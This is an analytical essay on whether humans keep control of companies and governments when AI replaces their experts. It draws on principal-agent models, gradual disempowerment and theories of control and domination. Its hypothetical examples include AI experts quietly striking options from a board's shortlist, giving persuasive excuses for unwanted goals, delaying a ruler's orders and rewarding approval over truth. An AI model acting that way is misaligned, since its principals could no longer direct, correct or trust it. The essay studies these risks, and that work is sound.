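# Whether humans who own and direct institutions keep control when AI replaces their experts

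## The question and the two main answers

One question in AI governance, with roots in economics and company law, is whether people keep control of an institution when artificial intelligence (AI) takes over its expert work. The question arises for companies, ministries and armies because the people at the top have rarely been able to do, or even judge, the work of the people below them. A shareholder in a drug company need not know any chemistry, a defence minister may never have served in the military, and most voters could not audit a budget, yet they all direct experts. If control has always worked this way, replacing the experts with AI might not change it. But the replacement might also remove something that control depended on and that nobody had reason to notice while the experts were human.

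The question is who decides what institutions do. This is separate from who receives their income, since a shareholder could lose all say over a company and still collect its dividends.

### A drug company with no human experts

Imagine a drug company incorporated in Delaware, as many large American corporations are. Its shareholders, directors and chief executive are human, and its scientists, lawyers and analysts are all AI systems. The company has two candidate drugs, one for heart failure and one for kidney disease, but only enough money for one late-stage trial. The AI scientists compare the laboratory results, the AI lawyers assess the patents, the AI analysts forecast sales, and together they recommend the heart drug. The chief executive reads a summary, asks some questions, gets clear answers and takes the recommendation to the board. The board approves it, although no one voting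 could have found an error in the toxicology.

A company lawyer would find little odd in that scene. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* places the business of every corporation under the direction of a board and requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Holders of a majority of the shares can remove directors, usually without having to give a reason. The board also needs the shareholders' consent for some major transactions, according to *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's corporate law site.

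Under the statute, a director is also "fully protected" when relying in good faith on reports from the company's officers or employees, or from carefully chosen outside experts. According to Uebler (2010), in *The Business Lawyer*, directors had had such protection for more than six decades. The clause covers officers, employees and "any other person", so it is unclear whether a report straight from an AI system would qualify. In the imagined company, a human officer, the chief executive, presents the report, which may be enough for the protection to apply.

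Economists call a person or body on whose behalf someone else acts a principal, and whoever does the work or gives the advice an agent. One person can be both. For example, the chief executive is the board's agent and the scientists' principal, and the directors are agents of the shareholders. The difficulty is that agents usually know things their principals do not, and may want different things. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory and the law of agency to what the software industry calls AI agents, systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. An AI expert is an AI system that does work a trained professional, scientist or administrator used to do.

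An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from those its principals want it to pursue. If the AI scientists recommended the heart drug because their training had rewarded proposals that boards like to approve, they would be misaligned even if the heart drug were the better one. An honest mistake about toxicology would not be a sign of misalignment. Carlier and Davidson point out in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI?* that this is close to the economists' problem, since in both cases the difficulty is getting agents to try to do what their principals want.

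The larger worry is called gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces people in them step by step, without a sudden takeover. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that competition is enough to cause this, without any plot among AI systems. A company that automates its laboratory gains an advantage over one that refuses, and governments face the same pressure. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already written in 2014 that direct human control becomes harder once machines do nearly all productive work, including management and investment.

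### Why people expect opposite things of the same company

Those who expect the owners to stay in control point out that the owners never understood the chemistry. When the scientists were human, the board could not check the toxicology either, but it still directed the company by setting aims and budgets, comparing results with promises, getting second opinions and dismissing people who disappointed it. If an AI chemist takes over the lab work, the owners still have their votes and money, so on this view they only benefit from more capable staff. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers, and finds it far from obvious that a more capable pool of candidates would leave the child worse off. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) lists two observations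 on the same side. People do not generally lose power by owning software that far outperforms them. They also avoid being overpowered by companies more competent than any individual, and they could treat AI systems the same way, by keeping track of which ones prove trustworthy and making them compete for users.

The opposing view accepts this history but draws a different conclusion from it. It holds that the board could direct scientists it did not understand because the scientists were people. They had reputations to lose and disagreed with one another. Some would have resigned or gone to a regulator rather than bury a bad result, and the company could not run without them. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that economies and states have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation. If that is right, the board of the all-AI company still has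 its vote but has lost the human staff who made it effective. It hears about the heart drug from AI systems, checks what it hears with other AI systems, and has no human employees to ask. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra on an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult allies. He cannot tell from interviews, work trials and references which applicants have his interests at heart, because a capable impostor can do well in all of them.

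Both sides use the analogy of a child in charge of a fortune. Hanson's monarch gains when the pool of candidates improves, which assumes that the child can pick reasonably well or that most candidates are reasonably honest. Cotra's heir cannot tell the applicants apart, and a better pool also contains people who are better at seeming trustworthy. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the principal has an independent way to check the agents, such as an ally, a rival adviser with different interests, or a test whose result the advisers cannot arrange. The record of human owners and human experts alone cannot settle this, because every case in it had people on both sides and the dispute is over how much that mattered.

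### The right to decide, the decision and the outcome

Arguments about a company like this one tend to merge three questions, and a person can give any combination of answers to them.

The board has the right to decide, within limits that the shareholders and the statute set, and replacing the staff with AI does not change that. An AI system cannot be a director of a Delaware corporation.

It is much harder to say who determines the decision. The board voted for the heart drug, but its vote may have added nothing to a choice the AI experts had already made. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, to study which coalitions are decisive, meaning which sets of participants can together settle a choice. They describe three ways the human role can shrink. People may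 drop out of the deciding group, as when the board stops voting on trials and lets the AI scientists approve them. AI systems may join the group, or they may shape which options reach it, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control.

At the drug company, the rule that directors must be human blocks only the second of these, and only in the boardroom. It does not prevent agenda control. Suppose the AI scientists had struck a third candidate, a cheap antibiotic, from the list months before the meeting. Humans would still cast every vote on the board, and a count of votes would show no change. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview from RAND, the American policy research institute where both researchers work, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three because people do not know about the missing options.

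Boards have always chosen from shortlists that their human staff drew up, so agenda control does not by itself distinguish a company with AI experts from one with human experts. The difference could be whether anyone outside the circle of advisers can put the antibiotic back on the list. The warning signs that Boudreaux proposes also need careful interpretation. He would watch how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI system's remit has become. A board that overrides its experts less and less may be losing control, or it may be getting better advice.

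The remaining question is whether the outcome is good for the principals, which is separate from whether they are in control. A board that is fully in charge might reject sound advice and waste the trial money on the kidney drug, or the AI experts might determine everything and make the shareholders rich. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the second possibility at the scale of a civilisation, where people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where it is heading. Some people in the industry regard that as tolerable. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected humanity to end up under the permanent rule of an AI system, with luck a benevolent one. He did not prefer this, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

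"Good for the principals" also leaves open who counts as a principal. A choice that benefits the drug company's shareholders may harm its patients. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales similarly distinguishes a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society from the loss of democratic control.

A numbered argument set out by AI Impacts shows how easy it is to confuse the questions. The argument is that AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions, so most decisions will go to them. They will also often be able to take decisions that nobody meant to give them, by manipulating the situation. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future, and if people lose control, the future will be bad by human values. Someone who thinks owners keep control can accept that most decisions will go to AI systems but deny that people therefore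 lose control. Employees already make nearly all the decisions inside a drug company, down to the choice of solvent, and nobody concludes that the board has lost control of it. But this person has to dispute the claim about manipulation, because an agent who can take decisions that nobody delegated is no longer an ordinary employee. The last step, from lost control to a bad future, needs its own argument, and the laboratory employee in Teslo's essay would not accept it without one.

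### What depends on the answer

If owners keep control, automating expert work is an ordinary staffing change. A board would ask about cost, quality and liability, as it does when it moves work to an outside contractor, and company law would at most need adjusting.

If owners and directors keep control in name only, they can lose it without anyone breaking a law or taking an owner's property. The drug company's share register and board minutes would look the same the year before and the year after. Shareholders would have no obvious claim to take to court, because their directors relied in good faith on advice, as the statute encourages them to do. There may also be no clear moment when control is lost. Each decision to delegate can make sense on its own, as Boudreaux says of the process in general, but together they can produce an organisation in which no human is really deciding anything.

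In 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced this worry, known as gradual disempowerment, to a general audience, though it adds little to the case for believing it. In the article, researchers warn that people could end up as thoughtless "approvers" of what machines propose. It gives the example of a hammer company whose chief executive has known the workers' families for years and does not want to dismiss anyone. A competitor installs robots and AI managers, customers buy its cheaper hammers, and the chief executive does the same, ending up as a human in charge of an AI staff, which is where the drug company example begins. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it, so no human is left who can fix things when they go wrong.

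In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they are full of feedback that makes matters worse and contain none that slows the decline, although people have repeatedly organised against new technologies, fought over them and changed their course. News coverage of the danger is a small example of such a reaction. His objection counts against any claim that the loss of control is inevitable. It counts less against the claim about the drug company, because alarmed shareholders would still need a way to find out what their AI experts were doing and to run the company without them.

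## What it means to control an institution

If shareholders cannot find out what their company's AI experts are doing, they still own the company and can vote out its directors, but whether they control it depends on what "control" means.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the recognised right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. People with formal authority often lack real authority. Aghion and Tirole note that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. A country's president controls only a small number of the decisions that the executive branch makes. The agents in these examples are all human, and seeing what changes when agents become much better informed requires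 a model.

### A model of who really decides

The model has one principal, "she", and one agent, "he". They might be a chief executive and the head of a division. At least three projects are possible, and before anyone investigates they all look the same. The principal can carry out one project or none, and doing nothing is worth zero to both. Some projects would be very bad for her and some for him, so neither would pick one blindly. Events then run in this order:

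1. Both investigate. With probability E the principal learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The agent's probability is e. Either can raise the odds by working harder, at a cost.
2. If the agent has learned the payoffs, he proposes the project he likes best, perhaps because it helps his career or is easy to carry out.
3. If the principal has learned them too, she ignores his proposal and picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her.
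4. If she has learned nothing, she approves what he proposes. If neither has learned anything, no project goes ahead.

Approving blindly is sensible here because the agent's favourite project is worth something to her on average, namely a share α of B. This share is the congruence between them, meaning how far the option the agent prefers is also good for the principal. In the simplest version only two projects are worth considering, each party gains from just one of them, and α is the chance that both gain from the same one. The principal's expected payoff is

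u_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

The first term covers cases in which the principal is informed and makes the choice herself. The second covers cases in which only the agent is informed and she approves his proposal. The last term is the cost of her effort. In the second set of cases, the agent has real authority because the principal has no reason to overrule him, although she could at any moment.

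As an illustration, suppose her best project is worth 100 and, to keep the sums simple, effort costs nothing. With human experts, she knows the payoffs 50% of the time and they know them 60% of the time. She replaces them with AI experts, who know the payoffs 99% of the time, but she can follow their work in only 2% of cases.

| | Human experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| She decides on her own knowledge | 50% | 2% |
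| She approves a proposal she cannot judge | 30% | 97% |
| No project goes ahead | 20% | 1% |
| Her expected payoff if congruence is 0.8 | 74 | 79.6 |
| Her expected payoff if congruence is 0.5 | 65 | 50.5 |

At a congruence of 0.8 she gains from the change, partly because good projects no longer go undiscovered. At 0.5 she loses, and at about 0.72 she does equally well under either arrangement. Whether she gains or loses, the share of decisions she makes on her own knowledge falls from 50% to 2%. She can therefore benefit from the change and still lose control. A chief executive who judged the new experts by the company's profits might be right that they were an improvement, but she couldn't tell from the profits who was choosing the projects.

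When learning takes effort, she also has less reason to keep up her own knowledge. Learning the payoffs gains her (1 − αe)B, the difference between choosing for herself and relying on the agent. At a congruence of 0.8, that gain drops from 52 with human experts to about 21 with AI experts. At 0.5, it still drops from 70 to 50.5, even though the AI experts serve her worse there. A principal who could still learn some toxicology may sensibly decide it is not worth her time.

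Replacing a human expert with an AI can also change the expert's incentive to inform a superior. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can share information that makes it easier for his superior to investigate projects. If she learns the payoffs and chooses for herself, he can expect a fraction β of the benefit he would get from his favourite project. If she doesn't learn them, he gets his favourite whenever he knows the payoffs himself, which happens with probability e. He therefore gains from informing her only if β is greater than e. If β is 0.8, a human expert who knows the payoffs 60% of the time is better off with an informed superior, while an AI expert that knows them 99% of the time is better off with an uninformed one. This matters only if the AI has its own preferences about the projects. The model assumes that every agent does, but a well-made AI scientist might not.

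The model suits a familiar division head better than an AI system whose aims nobody has established. It treats congruence as given and, in its basic form, always above zero, so blind approval never hurts on average. With misaligned AI experts, α could be negative, and a chief executive would have no obvious way to find out whether hers was 0.8 or 0.5. Economists also disagree about whether to assume that the human or the AI system is better aligned. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans analyse a case in which the AI system's choices are more closely aligned with the principal's and the human agent needs motivating. To keep the human working hard, the principal may let the human make decisions or adopt an AI system that may be biased.

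An ignorant principal is also less helpless than the table suggests. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that her formal authority becomes worthless only because of the payoffs they chose. If one of the projects the agent might propose would harm her, and he can prove which one in a way she can verify without effort, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that project out. Similarly, a board that could not follow the toxicology might withhold its vote until it saw proof it could understand. The value of its veto depends on whether such proof exists.

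Real authority is hard to measure from outside. Boudreaux proposes measuring it for AI by counting how often a principal overrules her agents, but a powerful principal can have a low count because agents who expect a refusal may never make the proposal. A superior may also fully understand a proposal and let it pass because the matter is small, which Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping. They suggest also looking at whom the decisions benefit and whom people inside the organisation try to please. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI system that controls the agenda, by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs between them, can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

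### Setting goals and getting them

Anyone who believes that owners keep control can easily answer the table by pointing out that most shareholders of a drug company have never made any of its scientific decisions on their own knowledge. If 2% means that owners have lost control, then these shareholders never had it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that fits this reply better. It defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. Success by luck doesn't count either, so someone who plans to win the lottery and does was not in control. Whoever sets the goals need not do the work. The paper's running example is a delivery company that decides which parcels should arrive when and leaves the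 driving to its drivers. The company steers them with routes, rules and bonuses, and it is in control if the parcels reliably arrive as planned.

Control in this sense has four requirements. The first is the ability to set goals and to change them when circumstances change. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport may lose the whole holiday by insisting on the original plan instead of taking another road or booking a later flight. Goals can also change for the worse without anyone noticing. Chin and colleagues give the example of a research community that drifts from wanting good research to wanting many publications. A board that learned from its AI experts what was possible and what was worth wanting could drift in a similar way without anyone overruling it.

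To achieve its goals, the principal then has to repeatedly sense what is happening, decide on a response based on an accurate picture of the situation, and intervene in time. Any of these steps can fail. A bus company that studies only the people who use its timetable app may cut routes that elderly passengers depend on, and its data will seem to support the decision. In the all-AI drug company, the scientists both run the trials and report on them, so the board learns about its own company from the agents it is supposed to direct.

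A working loop is of little use to a principal without enough capacity to respond. The idea comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who held that a regulator needs at least as many responses as its surroundings have ways of disturbing it. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard, and an office that can answer one complaint may be unable to handle a thousand. Capacity also counts only if someone will use it. A heater set never to run at full power is no better in a blizzard than a weaker one, and a board that could stop a trial but never would is much like a board that can't. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the related question of how many AI agents one expert can supervise without becoming exhausted or making too many mistakes.

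Finally, subordinates' goals have to be sufficiently aligned with the principal's, but only where they affect the principal's goals. Whether a driver is learning the guitar doesn't affect the delivery company, but the company loses out if he drives off with the truck, or if he scans each barcode at the right address to earn his bonus and keeps the parcel. Tighter rules reduce these risks but also leave drivers less room to deal with a closed road. Chin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between alignment and capacity, and note that a manager may have to give knowledge workers more freedom in their methods to get the result she wants.

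No principal meets these requirements perfectly. Kolt quotes the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, which explains that control over human agents is incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands."

People can also lose control at one level and keep it at another. A shepherd with a good dog controls the herd without controlling each sheep. If only four of the *Titanic*'s watertight compartments had flooded, the crew would have lost control of those compartments, but the ship could have stayed afloat. Five flooded, and the crew lost the ship. The surviving passengers lost their luggage and arrived late, but they still achieved their higher-level goals of staying alive and reaching America. Chin and colleagues conclude that any claim that control has been lost should specify who lost it and at what level.

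Both sides can accept that the drug company's shareholders never controlled the choice of molecule. They disagree about whether replacing the laboratory staff with AI would make the shareholders lose control of the company's aims.

In Chin and colleagues' definition, what counts as plausible and reliable depends on context, so an owner could seem to be in control by wanting only what the AI experts were going to deliver anyway. Their separate idea of control over a particular goal helps with this problem. Suppose the company's AI experts produce a good heart drug whenever the owners ask for one, but answer every request for a cheap antibiotic with persuasive reasons why it cannot be done. The owners control the first goal but perhaps not the second, and they would discover this only by asking for the antibiotic.

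### Power that nobody uses

Suppose the owners ask for many different things and always get them, but the AI experts could refuse at any time and nobody could do anything about it. Many people would hesitate to say that the owners are in control, and a tradition in political philosophy explains why.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, present-day civic republicans value political liberty most, and they understand it as non-domination, or independence from arbitrary power. The view owes most to the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit. For Pettit, someone who can interfere in another person's life at will dominates that person, even if he never does interfere. A kind master is better than a cruel one but still dominates the people under him.

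Bales uses this idea to separate several things that people conflate when they say AI could disempower humanity. One party has power over another if it can get the other to do something they would not otherwise do. This can be harmless. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent and benefit. Bales calls power domination only when it is illegitimate, and suggests that one sign of illegitimacy is that the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it or without regard for them. If AI systems ran crucial military and economic systems and could ignore all human pressure, they would plausibly dominate people in this sense even if they left them alone.

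In a second form of disempowerment, incapacitation, people lose the power to build a good life for themselves, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful activity. In a third, disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales defines disenfranchisement narrowly, so rule by one human dictator would not count, because a human would still be deciding.

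These distinctions show that people do not always lose power when AI systems gain it. Domination always has a victim, but the power to get things done can grow for several people at once. When a researcher cures cancer, the researcher becomes richer and more capable, and patients become more capable too. Similarly, a better AI chemist does not in itself take power from the shareholders. Any loss would have to come from how the AI system acquires its abilities or what it can do with them.

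Bales writes about humanity as a whole, but disenfranchisement also describes what might happen to the owners of one company. They could be rich, uncoerced and free to live as they like, yet have no influence over what their company does. Domination fits their situation less well. Theorists disagree about which unjust relations a theory of domination should explain, as another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and a shareholder who can sell her shares tomorrow is hardly the kind of victim republicans had in mind. Bales also allows that some people will deny that unused power disempowers anyone. Without settling that dispute, the owners can still ask the republican question of what would happen if the AI experts' aims came to conflict with their own.

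Owners could lose control of an institution even if no AI system takes it from them. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when a flood of AI-generated fake evidence leaves a court's judges unable to do their job, though no one dominates them.

### A taxi ride, an operation and a kingdom

Three familiar cases show how far these definitions agree.

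A taxi passenger asks for the station and lets the driver choose the route. If she does not know the city, he has real authority over that choice. She still controls the journey, as Chin and colleagues define control, because she chose the station, can change her mind on the way and will recognise the place when she arrives. Her control is incomplete, since she may pay for a detour without knowing it. The driver could lock the doors and take her somewhere else, but his licence, the police and the other people on the road restrain him whatever his character, and she can get out at the next red light. Hardly anyone would say that he dominates her. She needs no expertise because her goal is easy to state, she can easily tell when it has been met, and she can easily leave.

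A patient has only limited control over even a good surgeon. She has the formal authority to refuse a knee operation, but if she accepts the recommendation because she cannot judge it, the surgeon has made the real decision. She chooses the goal of walking without pain beforehand, but cannot set any goal under anaesthetic. Afterwards she will notice whether her knee still hurts, but she may never learn whether exercises would have worked as well. A successful operation leaves her with more power to live as she wishes. During it, however, the surgeon has almost complete power over her body, and other staff, the records they keep and the law stop that power from being arbitrary. If the surgeon employed everyone in the room, wrote all the records and chose who gave the second opinion, the patient would depend entirely on the surgeon's honesty, although an honest surgeon would still heal her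 just as well.

The hardest case is a monarch with an able minister. The minister reads the dispatches, drafts the decrees and picks the officials, the monarch signs everything, and the kingdom prospers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the monarch has formal authority and the minister has real authority. The monarch lives splendidly and so is not incapacitated, but may have no influence over the kingdom.

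Whether the monarch controls the kingdom's aims depends on what would happen if the monarch and the minister disagreed. Suppose the monarch wants peace and the minister wants war. If the army goes home when the monarch orders it to, the monarch was in charge of war and peace all along and had only delegated the daily business. If the order is met with one reasonable-sounding delay after another, the monarch had lost control earlier and is only now finding out. As long as the monarch and the minister agree, an observer could not tell these two kingdoms apart by their policies or prosperity. A republican theorist would say that they differed from the start, because only one of the ministers could safely defy the monarch.

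The monarch's case suggests that each definition goes wrong if used alone. Real authority over single decisions is too strict a test for owners, since it would deny control to the taxi passenger as well. Achieving one's goals is too lenient if those goals always happen to suit the agent. A better test combines the two later ideas: whether the principal could get something different if she wanted it, and whether that would still be true if the agent wanted to prevent it. For an actual principal, this comes down to a few questions:

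- If she chose a goal that the experts would not have chosen, would she get it?
- Can she find out whether her goals have been met from a source that the experts neither supply nor influence?
- Which decisions does she make on her own knowledge, do they include what the institution is for, and can anyone besides the experts add an option to the list?
- When something goes wrong, does she have the time, the people and the willingness to respond before the damage is done?
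- If the experts' aims turned against hers, what would stop them, and would it work without their cooperation?
- What would it cost her to reverse a decision or take the work back? Aghion and Tirole describe principals who let an agent act first and step in only when the harm exceeds the price of intervening, as a legislature does when it impeaches a president. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that this price rises once AI has replaced human expertise, because the institution has lost the ability to do the work itself and has already sunk money into the change.

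## How shareholders, voters and executives direct experts they cannot second-guess

The argument that principals can control experts whose work they cannot judge is that they need to know little about the work to do so. A board that doesn't understand a drug's chemistry can still see whether patients recovered, notice that two scientists with opposite interests agree, and find out who would lose their job over a mistake.

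A check is any arrangement that lets a principal without expertise detect, deter or correct bad expert work. Shareholders, voters and executives judge results, hear rival advisers, pay for independent audits and listen to complaints from the people affected. They also require experts to be licensed and legally liable, rely on reputation, and dismiss experts who fail them. Each check lets principals rely on knowledge that is easier to acquire than expertise in the subject, but they still have to get that knowledge from somewhere.

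### Waiting for the results

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) argues that a novice, someone with no usable opinions about a subject, can tell that another person has mastered it by seeing that person's claims turn out right. For example, hardly anyone can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone who is there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Goldman calls a statement esoteric for people who cannot assess its truth and exoteric for people who can, and the same statement can change from one to the other over time. If someone keeps making claims that nobody else can check until later, and they keep turning out right, a novice can infer that this person knows something, even without learning what it is. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor cures an ailment by picking one medicine out of tens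 of thousands.

A novice who has confirmed a few experts in this way can find more through them, since the people those experts trained or vouch for probably have similar abilities. A board could start with one head of research whose drugs had worked and let her choose the chemists and assess the outside consultants.

Judging experts by their results works only if the results arrive while they are still useful, someone other than the expert reports them, and there are enough of them to tell skill from luck. The manager of a bus company gets results every day, but a drug company may finish only a handful of late-stage trials in a decade, and each depends on much besides the judgement of the person who chose it. Goldman concedes that novices only occasionally know experts' records. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look them up.

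A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts such services with petrol, which buyers already know, clothes, which they can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it. A driver whose car runs well after a repair does not know whether it needed the new gearbox. Much expert advice to governments is similar. For example, ministers whose country nobody attacks cannot tell whether it needed the warships that experts recommended.

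### Setting experts against one another

When results come late or can't be seen, a principal can ask a second expert, but if the two disagree, she has to choose between them without knowing the subject. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified assessors think of them (including any credentials those assessors awarded), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

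Experts' arguments give a layperson limited help, because she can assess neither the technical premises nor how well they support the conclusion. But she can still watch how the experts argue. If one scientist answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, even if the layperson cannot judge any of the answers. Goldman considers this evidence delicate, because a well-coached witness can sound quick and fluent without knowing much.

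Counting heads is easier but can mislead, for a reason that Goldman sets out using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose a board gives a drug an even chance of being safe. Expert X endorses 90% of safe drugs and 30% of unsafe ones, so his endorsement is three times as likely if the drug is safe, and it raises the chance to 75%. What a second endorsement, from expert Y, adds depends on this ratio:

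P(Y endorses | X endorses and the drug is safe) / P(Y endorses | X endorses and the drug is unsafe)

If Y runs her own tests and is as accurate as X, the ratio is 3 and the chance of safety rises to 90%. If she signs whatever X signs, she is certain to agree whether he is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the board learns nothing. The board also learns nothing if she agrees with X 80% of the time regardless of whether he is right. If she reads X's report, agrees whenever he is right and catches half of his mistakes, the ratio is 2 and the chance of safety is about 86%. A second expert who relies on the first one's work is still useful if she is more likely to agree when he is right than when he is wrong.

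A small group of experts who think for themselves can deserve more weight than a large group who don't, but a board may have trouble telling which group it has hired. Goldman points out that two people in one field have often learned from the same third person, even if they never copy each other. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle that opinions which depend on one another add nothing. One reason to take his objection seriously is that followers choose whom to follow. If a careful doctor adopts all of a colleague's views, her choice is some evidence that the colleague is good.

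It is often easier for an outsider to discover experts' interests than to check their work. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published reports on new cancer drugs by who had paid for them. Of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Company scientists may have shaded their findings, or companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs they already expected to do well. A board can't tell which explanation is right, but either way it should treat a favourable report from an interested party as weaker evidence. A bias that a whole profession shares is much harder to spot, because whoever gives the second opinion will have it too.

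Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and doubts that a novice who tries to choose between rival experts will reliably reach a better justified judgement. But principals are often better placed than Goldman's novice, because they may not have to decide which of two experts is right. A board can often wait, order another test or choose an option that both advisers find acceptable. It can also change what the advisers stand to gain or lose.

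### Learning from people who might lie

Political scientists long disagreed about whether legislators who delegate to experts give up their power. Some assumed that officials would use their knowledge to mislead legislators, and others assumed that oversight was enough to prevent it (Lupia and McCubbins 1994, *Learning from Oversight*). In *Who Controls?*, published the same year, Lupia and McCubbins work out when each side is right.

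In one model of delegation, an expert, such as a ministry or a committee, proposes a new policy, and legislators either accept it or keep the existing one. Legislators get their ideal policy if they know enough to tell whether the proposal is better for them than the existing policy, and if the expert benefits most from proposing that ideal policy. If only one of these conditions holds, legislators end up no worse off than before. Delegating can leave them worse off only if neither holds.

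Legislators who are not experts can still learn enough about a proposal from someone who is informed, even if he might want to deceive them. Any of these conditions gives them some ground for believing him:

- He has visibly paid a price to act. If an official spends $100 worth of effort on a proposal, the change must be worth at least $100 to him, so it is probably not a trivial one.
- Lying would cost him something, such as a reputation for honesty or his place in the party.
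- He wants the same outcomes as they do.
- Somebody else may check what he says. The checker needs both the knowledge and a reason to reveal it, so a well-informed rival is ideal.

Lupia and McCubbins use a small example to show how a penalty for lying works. An adviser gets $11 if legislators keep the existing policy, $19 if they accept bill X and $24 if they accept bill Y, and only he knows which bill is before them. Talking them into a harmful bill would gain him $8 if it is X and $13 if it is Y. A $10 penalty for lying would deter him only if the bill is X, so if he praises the bill, the legislators can at least rule out a harmful X. In the full model he pays only if somebody exposes the lie, so the deterrent is the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. With an even chance of exposure, the expected penalty is $5, which deters neither lie. Deterring both would take a penalty of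 $26.

Lupia and McCubbins conclude from the model that an expert can leave a principal worse off only if several things are true at once. The expert must know things the principal doesn't and want something different. The principal must be unable to select a like-minded expert or acquire the expertise herself. All four conditions for learning must also be missing, and she must have no way to create them. This is perhaps the most exact statement of how ignorance is compatible with control. It also suggests that legislators who approve everything may still be in control, because experts hold back harmful proposals that they expect to be refused.

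Voters can reason the same way. If a teachers' union and a taxpayers' association usually oppose each other but both support a loan for a new school, a voter learns something about the loan without reading the accounts.

Learning is of little use to people who can't act on it. Lupia and McCubbins compare legislators in the United States, Britain and Japan as of the early 1990s. Members of Congress had the most informants, because the president, the two chambers and their committees compete to control the agenda. British backbenchers, the members of parliament without ministerial posts, had the fewest. They also needed their party's endorsement to stand for election, so a member who discovered a bad policy would risk her career by being the first to oppose it. Japanese legislators fell in between. The comparison is based on each country's rules and customs, not on how often legislators got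 what they wanted.

In the model, legislators are also protected only from proposals worse than the existing policy. If the existing policy is worth 0 to them, the proposal is worth 10 and an option nobody has mentioned is worth 100, well-informed legislators will still accept the proposal. They also have to know roughly what their informants stand to gain. Without knowing the adviser's three payoffs, nobody could have judged whether a $10 penalty was large enough.

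### Complaints from the people affected

A legislature doesn't have the staff to watch every agency constantly. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares routine inspection to police patrols and contrasts it with fire alarms, procedures that let citizens and interest groups find out what an agency is doing and complain about it. Legislators who rely on fire alarms avoid the work of patrolling, but they may look negligent to someone who counts only the patrols. Companies have fire alarms too. For example, a board with no training in toxicology can understand that reports of liver damage from a drug have tripled.

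Fire-alarm oversight depends on people who notice the harm, can reach the principal and have a reason to speak up. Seifter (2018) found that such people are often missing in the American states. State agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, fewer watchdog groups follow them closely, and the newspapers and broadcasters that cover them are shrinking. The same problem arises when harm is spread so thinly, or appears so late, that no one connects it with its cause.

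People who raise alarms also have aims of their own. A group may keep quiet about the failures of a policy it likes, or exaggerate failures to embarrass an official it opposes. Officials may then take more care to avoid bad news than to serve the public. A governor who fears headlines about one crime by a released prisoner may keep many harmless people locked up. And an alarm achieves nothing if every legislator leaves the response to colleagues.

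### Audits, licences, liability and reputation

Shareholders who can't examine a company's books can pay an auditor to do it. They then have to judge whether the auditor would tell them if the accounts were wrong, instead of judging the accounts themselves. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron until Enron's collapse in 2001, while also earning large consulting fees from Enron. An audit is most useful when the auditor can get evidence without relying on the people being audited, and would lose more by missing a fraud than by annoying a client.

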